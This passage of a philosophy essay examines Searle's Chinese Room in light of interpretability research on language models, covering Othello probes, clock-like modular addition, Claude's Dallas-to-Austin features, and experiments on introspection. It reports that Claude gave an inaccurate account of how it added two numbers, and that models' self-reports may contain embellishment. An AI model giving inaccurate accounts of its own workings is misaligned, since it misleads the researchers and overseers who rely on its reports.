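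The first answer has the same logic as the case of the two files. Suppose two computers run the same algorithm on the same numbers, but the first gets them from a camera pointed at a hamburger and the second from a random number generator. If only the first computer's states are about the hamburger, that is because of its connection to the hamburger, so running the algorithm isn't enough. If so, Searle was right about programs, but that doesn't settle the question for robots, which are more than programs.

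Harnad thought this defeats Searle's second answer. A computer could compare the temperature with a setting, as a thermostat does, but it couldn't replace the thermometer, because converting heat into a signal isn't a computation. Neither is converting light into a signal, which is the camera's job. Harnad therefore argued that if the operator handles only the symbols between the camera and the motors, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see the hamburger proves nothing about the robot. If he also does the camera's job, he has to look at the scene himself, and he sees the hamburger.

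Harnad showed that Searle can't be the whole robot in the way he claimed to be the whole computer after memorizing the rulebook. That doesn't mean a camera gives symbols meaning. A thermostat has a real thermometer, and few people think it knows anything about heat. Harnad himself required much more than a sensor. The system had to sort, name and act on things as well as a person can, with its basic symbols tied to what it senses.

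Language models that process images are a less clear case than robots. A typical small picture has 224 rows of 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The operator would do arithmetic on them much as he does on the numbers for words. Brinz's sorter handled pictures of bombs this way and never saw a bomb. He could have seen one if someone had told him how the numbers were arranged. He could then have colored in a grid of squares, recognized the picture and started to work out which boxes went with it. But he would have learned this by using his eyes and his knowledge of bombs, and neither book contained an instruction to do it.

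Wright thought that images supply the connection Searle had asked for. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get an answer that also explains what to cook with it. Brinz quotes the philosopher Anand Vaidya, who likewise held that training on images can ground a model's words. Images do give a model a shorter causal route to apples, through light and a lens rather than people's writing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think a route through other people's words could already be enough, in which case images would improve the model's connection to apples rather than create it.

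Havlík doubted that any such connection takes a system outside its own representations. Following Rapaport, he compared it to including a real cat with every dictionary. A person who looks at the cat connects the word "cat" with an inner representation of a cat, so the word is still connected only to another representation. If this objection is good, it also applies to people, who can talk about cats anyway. Havlík accepted that it applies to people and concluded that neither they nor language models need this kind of grounding.

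Agents, which use a model to operate other software, can also act. Suppose the operator runs an agent that orders food. After several thousand years of calculation, he copies out characters that get a hamburger delivered, but he knows no more about it than he did when he was moving the robot's arms. Developers can, however, train an agent by rewarding it when the right meal arrives, which is a better standard than people's ratings because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the order. The agent's function would then involve hamburgers more directly than that of a model trained only to predict text or please its raters, which makes it a better candidate for the theories based on selection.

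The chance file would order hamburgers as reliably as the trained file from its first day. According to a strict theory of this kind, its orders would mean nothing at first, even though the restaurant would fill them. If its owners kept using it because the right meals arrived, they would be selecting it for its success, and in time it might acquire the function that the trained file already had. Its symbols would then be about hamburgers, even though its weights had not changed.

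## What do the learned algorithms look like inside, and does that weaken the analogy?

The trained file and the chance file run the same algorithm, although nobody wrote it. To identify such an algorithm, researchers study the numbers a network produces as it runs. They have worked out almost everything that some very small networks do, and parts of what a few large language models do. What they have found looks very different from matching squiggles with other squiggles. But an operator running the same model would write down the same numbers, so it isn't obvious that these findings weaken Searle's argument.

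### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often start with a *probe*, a small program that predicts some fact from a network's activations. In the earlier two-unit network, the sum of the activations was a probe for whether something is an animal. In a network with thousands of units, nobody can spot the right sum by eye, so researchers train a probe on cases where they know the answer, then test it on new ones.

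A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To check, researchers change the activations while the network is running, so that the probe would give a different answer, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a small language model for the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The model was trained to continue lists of squares, such as "E3", that recorded the moves in 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received a board or any rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

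Because discs change color, the state of a square depends on much of the game so far. Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty, and at the best layer its error rate was about 1.7 percent. A powerful probe might compute the board from the moves by itself, so they tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Its error rate there was about 26 percent.

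They then changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different state for one square. In 1,000 such cases, the moves the model rated most likely contained an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was too complicated for such a probe. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple probe succeeds if it is trained to identify the discs of the player whose turn it is, instead of black discs, as the earlier probes were.

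### Adding by turning a clock

A probe can find a state without revealing the steps that produce it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps used by a single-layer network. It learned to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again at 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

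The network adds numbers as rotations around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees from twelve, and five more hours add 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

The network represents each position with two numbers, a cosine and a sine. If the clock has a radius of 1 and angles start at twelve o'clock, the cosine is the height above the center and the sine is the distance to the right. Nine o'clock is (0, −1) and five o'clock is (−0.87, 0.5). Two formulas from school trigonometry combine the turns:

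- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the position of two o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score, cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when turning back by *c* leads exactly to the top of the clock. Two o'clock scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock are close behind at 0.87. On a circle with 113 positions, the second-best answer would score 0.998.

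The network solves this problem by using several circles with different speeds and adding up their scores. Suppose the clock has a second hand that turns 150 degrees for each hour:

| Possible answer | Score at 30 degrees an hour | Score at 150 degrees an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One o'clock | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Two o'clock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three o'clock | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Four o'clock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
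| Seven o'clock | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Eight o'clock | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both hands, the right answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five speeds. Its predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five from its output, and improved when they removed everything else.

In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers, so it did well on pairs it had seen and badly on others. Over the next 8,000 passes the circles gradually formed, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly improved. It then lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose to almost 100 percent. So training first produced something like Block's table and later replaced it with a procedure.

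Networks trained with different settings can perform the same additions by different mechanisms, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained to multiply converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Its method had looked messier than the one for addition because researchers had analyzed it with mathematics suited to addition. To see how the conversion works, suppose we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. Then 2 can be written as 3², since 9 leaves 2, and 6 as 3³, since 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12.

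### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody has worked out a large language model this thoroughly. The individual units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so it helps to first find components that are easier to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labeled the features by looking at the texts that activated them, traced how the features affected one another, and tested the results by changing the original model's activations.

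In one test, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped the intermediate step.

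They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it explained only a small part of what the model did.

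Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a quicker way to read a model's states. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to a layer's activations would, on average over 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to write that token next or later. They could then list the words that a state makes a model more likely to write, including words it never writes. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the part of the state corresponding to "spider" for one corresponding to "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in two larger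 models.

In one experiment, a model had to give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese, and its middle layers contained the state for the English word "big". When researchers replaced that state with the one for "long", the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). Searle's operator, running this model by hand, would write down numbers that correspond to a word in his own language, and he wouldn't recognize the word.

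Some abilities do not depend on these states. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Fluent writing is therefore poor evidence that a model is using the states it needs to reason about what it writes.

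### Good predictions without the law

A network can predict well without discovering how the world works, though the Othello model might suggest otherwise. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have done this easily, but this model's predictions didn't follow the law. It behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for other questions about the same planets.

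Researchers have also had to correct some of the evidence that models converge on the structure of the world. As Kim recounts, Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models and image models arrange their representations in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Since one kind learns from text and the other from pictures, the world seemed to be all they had in common. Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual measures of similarity depend partly on the size of the networks. After they corrected for this, much of the overall similarity disappeared, but things close together in one model still tended to be close together in the other. Two models might both put "mountain" near "river" but arrange their representations very differently overall.

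Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) went further in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, arguing that language models rely mainly on which words occur together and therefore fail to form representations of people and things that stay consistent throughout a text. A model can have a usable state for Texas in one sentence and still lose track of who is who in a long story, so their claim is compatible with the Texas features. The success rates also support it, since even in the larger models 30 percent of the exchanges failed to produce the expected answer.

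Claude's method of adding two-digit numbers has elements of both pictures. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude added 36 and 59 by calculating that the answer was near 92 and, separately, that it ended in 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95. The last digit came from a memorized table of one-digit sums. But the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that had started in 1960. That year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. So even a memorized table can be part of something more general than a list of questions and answers.

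### What models write about themselves

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the model had computed the sum differently. The researchers suggested that it had learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes.

Kim reports that Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open-source models for self-knowledge by comparing the models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assigned to actual text. The researchers found no sign that a model had better access to its own probabilities than a similar model had to them.

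*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also gives evidence on the other side. Lindsey told models that someone might insert a "thought" into their activations. He then added the pattern for some concept, such as "all caps", and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and they almost never claimed to detect one when he had added nothing. In a successful trial, the model reported the insertion before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own text. But Lindsey cautioned that other parts of the model's report, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", might be embellishment.

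Twenty percent is low, but training can raise it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5 percent of insertions and identify 71.2 percent of the concepts, when tested only on concepts left out of the training. The paper presents this as evidence that models have an ability they don't normally show, but the training might equally have created the ability. The paper also reports that Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the basic result in open-source models and examined whether such models merely detect that something is unusual.

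Kim noted that Lindsey had tested different things from Song and colleagues, on mostly different models, so both could be right. A model's report can depend on the state it describes in some cases and just repeat what people usually say in others.

This matters for the room because Searle relied on the operator's report that he understands nothing. Suppose someone asks in Chinese whether the writer of the answers understands Chinese, and the reply is "Of course". That would be weak evidence of understanding, even if a defender of the systems reply might call it the system's own testimony. A model that learned from human writing would probably give the same answer whether or not it understood anything, just as Claude gave the schoolbook account of addition.

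### The same numbers on paper

Suppose the operator is running one of these models by hand, and a researcher visits the room. She copies the numbers from his papers, does the calculation that Gurnee and colleagues used, and finds "spider". She then replaces some of his numbers with the ones for "ant". He carries on with his arithmetic and, centuries later, hands out a 6 instead of an 8, without noticing that anything has changed.

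Every result about a model's inner states would also hold in the room, because researchers get these results by reading and changing numbers, and the operator writes down exactly those numbers. The same will be true of future results obtained this way. If the Texas features are a sign of understanding in the model, they are also a sign of it in the room, so anyone who is sure there is no understanding in the room has to conclude that such features aren't enough for it.

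The operator could run the small network that adds by hand, so this version of the room isn't open to the objection that it would take millions of pages or thousands of years. Each sum takes about 550,000 multiplications and additions, which would take him between six and seven days at one operation a second. At the end he would hand out the right symbol without knowing that he had added anything.

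If the operator knew enough mathematics, he could study his papers afterwards and discover that the lists of numbers for the 113 symbols lie on circles, and that the symbols combine like hours on a clock. He could pick out the symbol for 0, because adding it changes nothing, but he couldn't tell which symbol is 1. If we multiply every number by 5, starting again from 0 after 112, all the sums are still correct, so 5 could serve as 1, and so could any other number except 0. He also couldn't find out whether the symbols count hours, days or sheep. So Searle was too pessimistic about what someone can learn from the shapes of symbols and the rules for them, but he was right that the operator couldn't learn what they refer to that way.

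The findings do show that "matching squiggles" is a bad description of what would be in the room. If the rulebook merely paired the question about Dallas with "Austin", changing one intermediate step couldn't produce "Sacramento". If it had separate lists for each language, a change derived from an English sentence wouldn't alter the answers in Chinese. The operator's papers would contain an intermediate result that depends on "Dallas", affects the choice of city, and works the same way when the surrounding words change.

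This doesn't weaken the intuition that the operator understands no Chinese, and may strengthen it, since he could have the state for "big" in front of him and still not know what the question was about. But anyone who pictured a phrase book, and for that reason denied that the room as a whole understands Chinese, should now be less confident.

Searle's considered objection, that the rules are formal, still applies to learned algorithms. It would apply even if the learned rules turned out not to be formal in the logician's sense. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) raises this possibility. In logic, whether a conclusion follows from "all A are B" doesn't depend on what A and B are, but the rules a network learns might give different results for different subject matter. The operator in Searle's room could follow such rules too. If the numbers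 for hamburgers differed from those for lobsters, he would get different results, but he would still be responding to the shapes of the digits.

### A board that nobody played on

A metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room gets warmer and switches off the heating. Because the strip's position tracks the temperature and controls the heating, it might be *about* the temperature, even though the strip doesn't understand heat.

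A probe alone shows only that a network's states correlate with something. The theories of representation that Williams discussed require more, but the Othello model seems to meet their conditions. Changing its states changes its moves, and it chooses legal moves because those states match the board. So it represents the board in a respectable sense.

But a program generated the 20 million games, and nobody played them on a board. The position after 30 moves follows from the list of moves, so one could also say that the model's states represent a complicated property of the list. Both descriptions predict the same output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. Such a mapping fits anything with the right structure, as in Searle's argument about reinterpreting symbols. If people later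 played the same games with real discs, the model's states would match those discs too, without any change inside the model.

Interventions seem to make a model's states wrong, and being able to be wrong is often taken as a mark of meaning, but whether a state is wrong depends on what the system is for. If someone holds a lit match under the thermostat's strip, the strip is wrong about the temperature of the room and right about its own. Which of these counts depends on the thermostat's purpose, which we can't learn by measuring the strip. The same problem arises for the model in which Li and colleagues changed one disc. It is natural to say that the model was then mistaken about the game, and this correctly predicts which illegal moves it will favor. But the altered activations are wrong only if the model's job is to keep track of the actual game, rather than just to produce moves that fit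 its current state.

The best candidate for an internal state that is about the world may be a map. As Kim reports, Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that Llama 2 models, which had learned only from text, represented the geographic coordinates of places, and that changing the relevant units changed the models' answers to questions about space. A list of word pairs would not contain such a map. But the models must have learned it from what people wrote about those places. The map may therefore show how much of the world's structure text contains, without settling whether the models' states are about the places or about the text.

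The labels that researchers use can hide this problem. People outside the model supplied the label "Texas", just as people outside the room supplied the names "script" and "story" in Searle's original scene. The label isn't arbitrary, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before testing them, and a wrong label would have led to wrong predictions. But the predictions were about which words the model would write. Gurnee and colleagues defined their states even more directly by the words that the states make more likely. A state that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" could pass every such test whether it was about Texas itself or only about how people use the word "Texas". To tell which, a researcher would have to look beyond the numbers, at how the model got that state and what connects it to Texas.
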